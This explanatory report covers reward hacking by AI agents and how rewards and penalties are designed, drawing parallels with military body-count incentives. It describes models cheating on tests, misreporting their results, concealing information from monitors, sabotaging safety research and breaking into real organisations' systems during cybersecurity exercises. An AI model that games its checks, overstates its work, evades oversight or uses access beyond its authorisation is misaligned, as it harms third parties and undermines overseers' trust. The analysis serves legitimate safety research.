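To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to a model that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The main result comes from a single training run, though, and released models also go through safety training.

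The study does not refute Turner's claim that agents will not come to value reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pursues the grader's approval only as a means to something else. An officer who inflates a body count to get promoted may likewise want the promotion only so that he can support his family. Such an officer and the late version of o3 both act on what they expect their evaluator to reward, even when that conflicts with what they were told to do.

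### Cheating on tests

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, reported that leading models were reward hacking. It also tried changing the instructions. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Addition to the instructions | Attempts with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
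| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

Differences of ten points could be due to chance if METR made few attempts with each instruction. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the cheating.

METR was testing the model rather than training it, so a high score brought no reward. Most Colombian soldiers stopped murdering civilians when the rewards and risks changed, but a disposition strengthened by training can remain after the rewards stop. The model may instead have acted as if a grader were still rewarding it, as the results for o3 would suggest.

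Cheating can also make the measurement unreliable. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. When it excluded those attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an uncertainty range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring time horizons near 270 hours, and it was especially uncertain about this model.

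Agents also take shortcuts to real successes. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of programming problems. Rogero reports that the reviewer judged 63 percent of the successful attempts to have retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. Those attempts did repair the software, but the score was weak evidence of whether Claude could repair software that nobody had already fixed.

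Studies disagree about whether more capable models cheat more often. Cursor found that they generally do, while tests on the SpecBench benchmark showed the opposite. Task difficulty seems to matter, because one study found that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. This fits the calculation above, in which tampering spreads fastest where honest work rarely succeeds.

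### From cheating to other misconduct

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined whether learning to cheat affects other behaviour in its November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it on real programming tasks. Rogero writes that learning to manipulate rewards drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

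When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, learning to do it led to much less misconduct elsewhere. Strict instructions against it made sabotage and lying more likely. One possible explanation is that rewarding a model for a forbidden shortcut teaches it to ignore its instructions, which does not happen when the shortcut is permitted. But researchers do not understand well why the method works, and later work has found gaps in it.

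The Colombian army's official rules also forbade the murders that its rewards encouraged. If people learn in the same way, a soldier who got leave for a murder might have concluded that the army's other rules did not matter either. Some officers later obstructed investigations, but fear of prison explains that at least as well.

The study shows what can happen after a model learns to cheat, but because the researchers supplied the hints, it does not show how often models discover cheats by themselves.

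### Harm to outsiders

On 30 July 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. In each incident, the model's task was to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error in the test environment had left a connection open.

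In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and examined the others in more depth.

| Model | What it did | How it regarded its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package and entered a security company's database | Usually described the internet as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with a name like the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
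| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated organisation's systems | Thought the internet was a replica, then stopped when it realised the target was real |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task | Assumed the systems were part of the exercise |

Mythos 5 had read that an employee of the fictional company would regularly install a software package whose name nobody had registered. It decided to publish a password-stealing package under that name. Registering an account required an email address, so it looked for a phone number, and for cryptocurrency to pay for one, before finding a free email service. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software. One of these systems leaked the password that let Mythos 5 into the database.

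The evidence that all this was real was fairly plain. When Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to other copies of Mythos 5, they judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated the incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet for only 1 percent of its actions. The disputed American method of counting drone-strike deaths was similarly biased towards one conclusion.

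The researchers then reran the model from just before it committed to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45 percent of reruns, much as before. It stopped publishing the package by its original route only when it was told unambiguously that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

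### Did reward training cause the incidents?

The assessment does not prove that reward training caused the biased reasoning. Anthropic looked for a single root cause and did not find one. Milder forms appeared during reward training but did not become more common over time. For Mythos 5, they fell from 3.4 percent of training episodes early on to 2 percent late in training. If rewards had consistently strengthened this reasoning, we would expect a rise.

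Other evidence does point to reward training. In about 0.025 percent of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. The surroundings were in fact simulated, and in some of these tasks a flaw had made the intended solution impossible. A model trained mainly in simulations might assume it is in one whenever it is unsure.

Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of another incident, in which OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and data. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that encourage reward hacking carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of the production models did. The experiment shows that such training can make these attacks more likely, but not that it did so in the models behind the four incidents.

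Developers can also reduce the problem by changing which outcomes they reward in training. Anthropic made some tasks deliberately impossible and rewarded the model only if it accepted failure and did not try to get around the obstacle. A version of Mythos 5 with more training on tasks like these scored an average of 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

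The original attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be a clearer case of training strengthening misconduct. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models had exploited one of the company's internal software systems for more than two months, first to pass messages and later to gain administrator control, while OpenAI, unaware, kept training them. OpenAI discovered the problem after a crash, fixed it and continued training. Days later the models found another way in and soon attacked Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their tests.

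Rogero argues that the training reinforced the models' cooperative search for exploits. The sequence of events fits this explanation, but comparing these models with ones trained on a secure system would test it better.

### Overstated results

Agents can also misrepresent their results when they write up their own work. The research organisation Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. In the full report, Owen attributes that result to GPT-5.6 Sol, gives a figure of 2 percent for Claude Fable 5, and finds that the models' write-ups overstated what they had achieved.

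A battalion that reported its own kills had a similar opportunity to exaggerate. But Epoch's test does not show that rewards caused the exaggeration. Language models may instead have learned to exaggerate from scientific papers and company announcements, which also tend to present results favourably.

Exaggeration also occurs in ordinary work. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce examined real programming sessions and found that agents often overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained severe cases.

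### How AI agents differ from soldiers

AI agents leave far better records than soldiers do. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases of similar severity. In Colombia, investigators are still adding names to the list of victims almost two decades later.

But records can mislead the people and programs that read them. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning described the internet as simulated. When the researchers showed the program only the actions, it flagged about 50 percent. Cano's count of bullet wounds in Rio likewise had an advantage over police reports because it didn't rely on the officers' own account.

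Researchers can also rerun an agent from a chosen moment with one fact changed. Nobody can do this with a Colombian platoon, for example by changing its commander, so it is hard to separate the effect of the rewards from everything else. Reruns are limited because researchers have to simulate how the outside world would respond, but they can help show whether the first run was typical. In its original run, the internal research model stopped attacking when it identified its target as real, but in most reruns it carried on.

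Nobody can promise an AI agent a promotion or threaten it with a worse post, but the people who train it have careers and customers. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of the tasks that reward accepting failure, and another version without them. The company released the second version, which its employees found much more usable, although tests had shown that it behaved slightly worse. Anthropic now considers removing those tasks a mistake. Developers who choose among versions in this way can select for the wrong qualities, much as an army's promotion system can.

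Errors by AI agents could be more serious because agents act quickly and there could be so many of them. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in a single run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, although this is an upper bound that assumes they run on cheap models. If each did one task a day and one task in a million caused serious harm, there would be about 2,000 serious incidents a day.

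Colombian brigades differed greatly in how many civilians they murdered, partly because their commanders differed. Copies of one AI model, by contrast, have the same dispositions, so a flaw can appear wherever the model is used. A developer can also correct all the copies at once, which no army can do with its officers.

Some soldiers refuse to kill civilians whatever the reward, and others testify against their superiors. AI agents may lack such scruples, or their scruples may depend too much on the situation. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task, and Opus 4.7 attacked much less often in reruns that suggested nobody had authorised the attack. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 to leave all systems outside its task alone, it stopped immediately in 90 percent of reruns. When it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 percent.

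## How should rewards be set for autonomous agents that face an adversary?

An agent rewarded only for correct hits has a reason to attack on the slightest suspicion. The simplest remedy is to penalize mistakes. Suppose a correct action earns r, a wrong one loses c, and doing nothing earns zero. An agent that is right with probability p gains pr − (1 − p)c on average by acting, so acting is better than doing nothing when p is greater than c/(r + c). If c is nine times r, the agent must be more than 90 percent sure.

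### The price of a false alarm

Designers can also start from the confidence they want and work out the price. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling a model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and charging t/(1 − t) points for a mistake when a correct answer earns one. A threshold of 90 percent gives a penalty of 9, and one of 75 percent gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for the second case, a slip that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) corrects.)

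Telling an agent about a penalty may not be enough to change its behavior. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically declined to answer less than 1 percent of the time, and more than 10 percent of their answers were wrong.

The researchers then built the penalty into the training of a small language model. It worked on logic puzzles and received one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know".

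| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed | Wrong answers | Puzzles the model declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | About 15% | Almost none |
| 1 to 5 | 50–83% | Under 2% | 5–10% of easy ones, 60–95% of hard ones |
| 10 | 91% | Under 1% | About 10% of easy ones, over 95% of hard ones |
| 20 | 95% | None | All |

The last row is a failure of training, because answering some puzzles would have scored higher than answering none. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the model from the third row with a 20-point penalty for each mistake, it still averaged 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that never answers scores zero.

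The threshold also works only if the agent can judge its own accuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that such a rule creates an incentive but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. An agent that is wrong half the time when it is 95 percent sure will still act too often.

False alarms can also spread because the reward for a hit is too large. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to say whether a program was correct or buggy. A model earned a fixed reward for answering "correct", and nobody checked that answer when the program was faulty. It earned a different reward for answering "buggy", but only if it supplied an input that made the program fail. No such input exists for a correct program, so calling one buggy earned nothing.

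Even so, when a bug report on a faulty program earned on average three times as much reward as "correct", two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. When it earned twice as much, they did no worse on correct programs than before training. Training a model to call faulty programs buggy also makes it more likely to call similar-looking correct programs buggy. A designer who wants few false alarms therefore has to limit the reward for accurate bug reports as well as penalize false ones.

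Scoring rules can penalise false alarms in other ways. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws. *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes one of the entries, explains that the organisers multiplied each team's points by a measure of its accuracy. *SoK* (2026), a review of the contest, reports that Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the accuracy penalty, but the penalty put Trail of Bits in second place, 8.7 points ahead of Theori.

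Capping the penalty is riskier. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) describes a benchmark that deducts a point for each wrong claim, up to 20 percent of the points for that part of the test. An agent that has reached the cap loses nothing by making another wrong claim, just as Rio's police had no more money to lose once an area had exceeded its ceiling. The benchmark also penalizes agents for submitting far too many claims, which partly solves this problem.

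### How often to check claims

An agent that reports its own results can also invent them. Let b be the reward for a false claim that is accepted, F the fine for one that is detected, and d the probability of detection. Fabrication earns (1 − d)b − dF on average, which is negative when d is greater than b/(b + F). Suppose b is 12, the number of points a Ukrainian crew has earned for killing an infantryman. Deterring fabrication then requires a detection rate above 50 percent if the fine is 12 points, but only above 10 percent if the fine is 108.

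The detection rate, d, is the share of fabricated claims that auditors both examine and recognise as fabricated. If they examine one claim in five and recognise half of the fabrications they see, d is 10 percent.

A large fine lets auditors examine fewer claims, but honest agents lose more points when auditors wrongly reject their claims. Suppose auditors reject 5 percent of the true claims they examine. With a fine of 12 points, they must examine every claim, and 5 percent of honest agents lose 24 points each, which is the fine plus the reward they should have received. With a fine of 108, they examine one claim in five, and 1 percent of honest agents lose 120 points each. The average loss is 1.2 points per honest agent in both cases, but the larger fine concentrates it on fewer agents.

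Large, rare penalties also cause a problem in training, because a widely used procedure compares several attempts at the same task and divides their scores by how much those scores vary. Bottman and Oblomkov note that this division moves the threshold at which honesty becomes the better-rewarded strategy.

Suppose four of eight attempts fabricate a claim and the other four do not. At a detection rate of 10 percent, all four fabrications go undetected in about 66 percent of such groups, and their adjusted scores after the division add up to +4. If the auditor catches one, the four scores add up to only about −1, although the fine was 108. Training would then strengthen fabrication at a detection rate that should have made it unprofitable. With a fine of 12 and a detection rate of 50 percent, gains and losses are the same size and the distortion disappears.

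The formula fails if the agent can change the detection rate, d. In the Colombian model, stronger rewards made it more profitable for an officer to weaken the courts. Larger fines similarly give an agent that can hide its fabrications more reason to do so. Lowering the detection rate by one percentage point gains it 0.24 points when the fine is 12, and 1.2 points when the fine is 108. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that light, infrequent penalties failed to stop reward hacking, and that auditors with random errors worked better than equally accurate ones whose errors a model could learn to exploit.

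An experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows how an agent can satisfy an auditor and still break the rule. A language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time.

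Ordinary training taught the model to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The decision step could then infer the applicant's nationality from the tone, and the monitor almost never flagged anything. Swapping the nationalities in the applications made the model's decisions much worse, which confirmed that it was using nationality.

The reward for correct decisions was apparently enough to produce this concealment, and the monitor's penalty probably did not cause it. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it.

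### Approving steps instead of paying for outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues' method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, removes the benefit of preparing a later cheat. In ordinary training, an early step gets credit for rewards that arrive later. MONA works differently:

1. The agent takes one step.
2. An overseer scores how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
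3. Training strengthens or weakens the step according to that score and any immediate reward. Later rewards have no effect on it.

In the loan experiment, a negative tone in the summary helped only at the next step, so training under MONA did not reinforce that tone. The model's decisions were about as good as they could be without knowing the applicant's nationality.

In another experiment, a simulated robot earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. The robot could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that a robot with ordinary training cheated in 91.5 percent of games. A robot trained with MONA never cheated, and it did the task as intended in 99.9 percent of games.

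MONA depends on the overseer judging the plan rather than its results. Farquhar and colleagues tested an overseer that scored each loan summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the model and checking whether the resulting decision was correct. The model again learned to covertly include nationality in its summaries. An army would make the same mistake if its officers approved patrol plans before departure but judged them by how many kills similar plans had produced.

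MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing software that just repeats the expected answers to a test. It may also prevent good moves that the overseer does not understand. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move, and surprising moves are especially valuable against an opponent.

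A human overseer is also expensive. Heath replaced the person with a small trained program and saw no cheating, but this was a pilot with far less training than the original experiment. The robot did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time, and a robot that fails this often has little opportunity to cheat.

Scores for individual steps can also become targets. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), video-editing agents' step scores kept rising during training while their results got worse. Phasing out the step scores early in training solved most of the problem. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that an agent rewarded for repeated attempts at a repair can run the same test again and again. Its remedy is a check that can deduct points for such repetition but never award any.

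### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it fits the behaviour they already know. In ordinary traffic, for example, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. But when the researchers trained simulated self-driving cars to raise the average speed, the cars blocked the ramps onto the motorway. This sped up traffic on the motorway, but the drivers on the ramps never reached their destinations.

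Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy relative to a trusted policy, such as normal driving. The proxy must correlate with the true goal in the situations that the trusted policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if an agent trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the trusted policy does.

Their method lets the agent pursue the proxy but charges it for leaving familiar territory. It maximises

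proxy reward − σ√(1 − ρ²) × √χ²

where σ is how much the proxy reward varies under the trusted policy and ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. The last term, χ², measures how far the agent's mix of situations and actions has moved from the trusted one. If the correlation is perfect, the charge is zero.

The penalty rises steeply when the agent more often takes actions that the trusted policy rarely takes. If the trusted policy blocks a ramp in 1 percent of cases and the agent does so in 2 percent, √χ² is about 0.1. If the agent does so in 10 percent, √χ² is about 0.9. In practice, the researchers train a second program to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the trusted policy's, and they set a larger penalty for behaviour that is easy to recognise as the agent's.

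The method compares situations as well as actions because small differences in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked similar to the trusted policy but led to dangerous glucose levels.

The table gives median scores on the true goal. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Simulation | Trusted policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Proxy with the charge | Trained on the true goal |
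|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot replies | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in every row of the results table. It achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement over the trusted policy in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 11 percent in the pandemic one. These results use the best strength of the penalty, which the researchers found by looking at the true goal, and a designer who needs a proxy could not do this.

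Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) address this in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* by training the agent for the worst of all the true goals that fit the assumed correlation. Their agents did better in the worst case, but Liu and colleagues warn that too broad a range of possible goals can make an agent overly cautious. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a limit of the original approach. If the best policy is very different from the trusted one, a penalty strong enough to stop reward hacking also blocks the improvement.

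The situations an agent meets depend partly on the enemy's actions, so a new enemy tactic can make a well-behaved agent look as if it has strayed from known behaviour. An agent that stays close to known behaviour is also easier for the enemy to predict. The trusted policy must also deserve trust. If an army chose León Durán's battalion as its model because it had the most kills in its brigade, it would be telling its agents to stay close to behaviour that included murder.

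### Rewards in simulated air combat

In 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest of simulated dogfights between computer agents. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes an entry that combined several specialised policies. One policy lost the same amount of reward at any distance for being in the opponent's line of fire, and it learned to evade hard. Another lost more at close range than at long range, so it evaded less and took more risks.

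The designers could thus penalize the agent for endangering its own aircraft, which the German air force's count of victories never did for pilots. DARPA has since tested AI agents in a real fighter, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. But a duel between two known aircraft doesn't test the hardest part of the false-alarm problem, because there are no bystanders and the agent knows who the enemy is.

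### Rewards for defending a network

Automated network defence offers better evidence about rewards. In a simulation, a defending agent can scan computers, restore compromised ones and sometimes place decoys, while an attacker tries to spread through the network. Designers usually give these agents dense rewards, which score every step and combine many bonuses and penalties. A sparse reward scores only a few states, such as when no computer is compromised.

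*Less is more?* (Bates, 2025) found that sparse rewards could train more effective defenders. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) then compared five rewards in networks of 2 to 50 computers. The table gives the average number of compromised computers.

| Reward at each step | All networks | 50 computers |
|---|---|---|
| +1 if none compromised, −1 if all are | 2.00 | 6.58 |
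| +1 if none compromised | 2.69 | 9.75 |
| −1 per compromised computer, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 16.06 |
| −1 per compromised computer | 6.29 | 17.78 |
| −1 if all compromised | 10.29 | 26.76 |

The best rewards are given for keeping the network secure, regardless of how many attacks the agent stops. The worst one penalises only total defeat, so the agent receives no penalty whether one computer is compromised or 49. A fairly good agent also has almost nothing more to learn from this reward.

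In a more realistic network of 13 computers, the advantage was small. Agents with the second reward in the table allowed 1.29 compromised computers on average, compared with 1.41 for agents with the standard dense reward. But in their worst 5 percent of tests they allowed 3.11, compared with 2.02 for the dense reward. The attacker also disrupted their most important server more often, 0.28 times per test compared with 0.03. A defender who worries most about rare disasters might reasonably keep the dense reward.

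The sparse reward worked partly because each test began with a secure or nearly secure network and the agent could earn points from the start. The researchers also knew which computers were compromised. A real network can look secure while an intruder hides in it, and a defender rewarded for that appearance would have a reason to search less carefully for intruders, similar to that of the New York commanders who discouraged crime reports.

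### Decoys and other adaptation by the opponent

The attackers in these network simulations follow a script and do not study the defender or change their methods, so the results are weak evidence about opponents who do. Turn order alone made a large difference. In the 50-computer network, agents with the best reward allowed 0.9 compromised computers when the attacker always moved first, and 18 when the order was random and the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row.

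Decoys can help either side. When the defender could place them and always moved first, 23 of 25 agents trained with the second reward in the table kept the whole 50-computer network secure. On a battlefield, decoys can make a well-chosen penalty obsolete. Suppose 19 of every 20 objects that look like tanks are tanks and the other is a civilian vehicle. If hitting a tank earns r and hitting the civilian vehicle carries a penalty of 9r, attacking any such object earns 0.5r on average.

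Now the enemy adds one convincing decoy for every tank, and hitting a decoy wastes ammunition worth 0.5r. The average gain falls to about 0.01r, and with a few more decoys, holding fire would be better. An agent trained before the decoys appeared will keep attacking. If the reviewers also mistake decoys for tanks, further training will teach it to prefer decoys, because they do not move or shoot back.

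Separate penalties for wasted ammunition and civilian deaths at least let a designer change one without changing the other. But a trained agent usually needs more training before a new reward affects it, whereas Ukrainian crews can read a new list of rewards. In the meantime, the opponent knows how the agent will behave. Designers can shorten the delay by training agents against opponents that also learn, though these opponents will discover only tricks that the simulation allows.

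### Prohibitions and outcomes that earn nothing

An agent may cause a penalised harm if the reward for doing so exceeds the penalty. If destroying a headquarters earns 1,000 points and each civilian death loses 100, a strike that kills nine civilians still gains 100 points. A fixed prohibition removes that option, for example by having separate software refuse any strike near a hospital. Prohibitions suit irreversible harms that the software can reliably recognise.

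The prohibition should not rely on the agent's cooperation. The Claude models that broke into real companies had been told they had no internet access, and a working block on that access would have stopped them.

Laidlaw and colleagues note that constraints shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints. A prohibition on strikes near hospitals, for example, must define how near is too near, and an opponent who learns the distance can place its guns just within it. A government may accept this to protect the patients, but it should expect the enemy to take advantage.

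Other outcomes are worth measuring but not rewarding. A commander needs to know enemy losses, for example, but an agent can raise the number by killing the wrong people. Farquhar and colleagues kept a set of better software tests out of training and used them to find that a model with excellent scores on its own easy tests was writing poor software. If the better tests had been part of the reward, the model might have learned to cheat on them too.

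The drawback of leaving a measure out of the reward is that training does not directly improve the agent's performance on it. The measure can also still become a target indirectly, if the developer releases whichever version of the agent scores best on it. It stays more trustworthy if the developer uses it to reject bad versions and seldom to choose among good ones.

### Do heavy penalties make agents passive?

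Critics of heavy penalties can point to the logic-puzzle model that stopped answering. Training works by comparing the scores of different attempts, so if every attempt is "I don't know", they all score zero and there is no difference to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) gives a theory of this failure, which several other research groups had seen in practice.

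An air defence agent that never fires also does harm, because it lets every drone through. The threshold should therefore include m, the harm done by ignoring a real threat. Acting then has the higher expected reward when p is greater than c/(r + c + m). With r = 1 and c = 9, the agent must be 90 percent sure if m is zero but only 47 percent sure if m is 9. Leaving out m makes the agent more passive than intended, and exaggerating it leads to many false alarms.

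Rewarding restraint needs similar care. If holding back scores s, the threshold becomes (c + s)/(r + c). *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) tested small changes in s with r and c both set to 1. When declining to answer scored −1, the same as a mistake, models answered nearly everything. Raising the score to −0.9 should have made them decline only questions they had less than a 5 percent chance of getting right, but the share they answered dropped abruptly. Further increases made little difference. Designers may therefore be unable to fine-tune caution by adjusting the reward for restraint.

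Some passivity is temporary. With a penalty of 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' model declined 97 percent of easy puzzles early in training, but only about 10 percent later. Teaching the skill before lowering the reward for it may also help. In another experiment, Bottman and Oblomkov first gave a model a large reward for honest answers that a program could check, then reduced the reward. The model remained honest in at least 67 percent of the relevant cases, compared with at most 47 percent for models that received the smaller reward from the start.

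Passivity also does less harm if another agent can take over. When a model declined a puzzle, Mohamadi and colleagues passed it to a less cautious model, and this method reached 88.1 percent accuracy with an average of 2.2 models per puzzle. Asking the same model again whenever it declined raised accuracy from 77.5 to 92.5 percent.

Neither approach would be safe for decisions about whom to attack. The first sends the most doubtful cases to the least cautious agent, so a person should decide those cases. The second lets a commander keep asking until the agent agrees. If an agent wrongly identifies a civilian as hostile 5 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, asking it ten times raises the chance of at least one wrong identification to about 40 percent.
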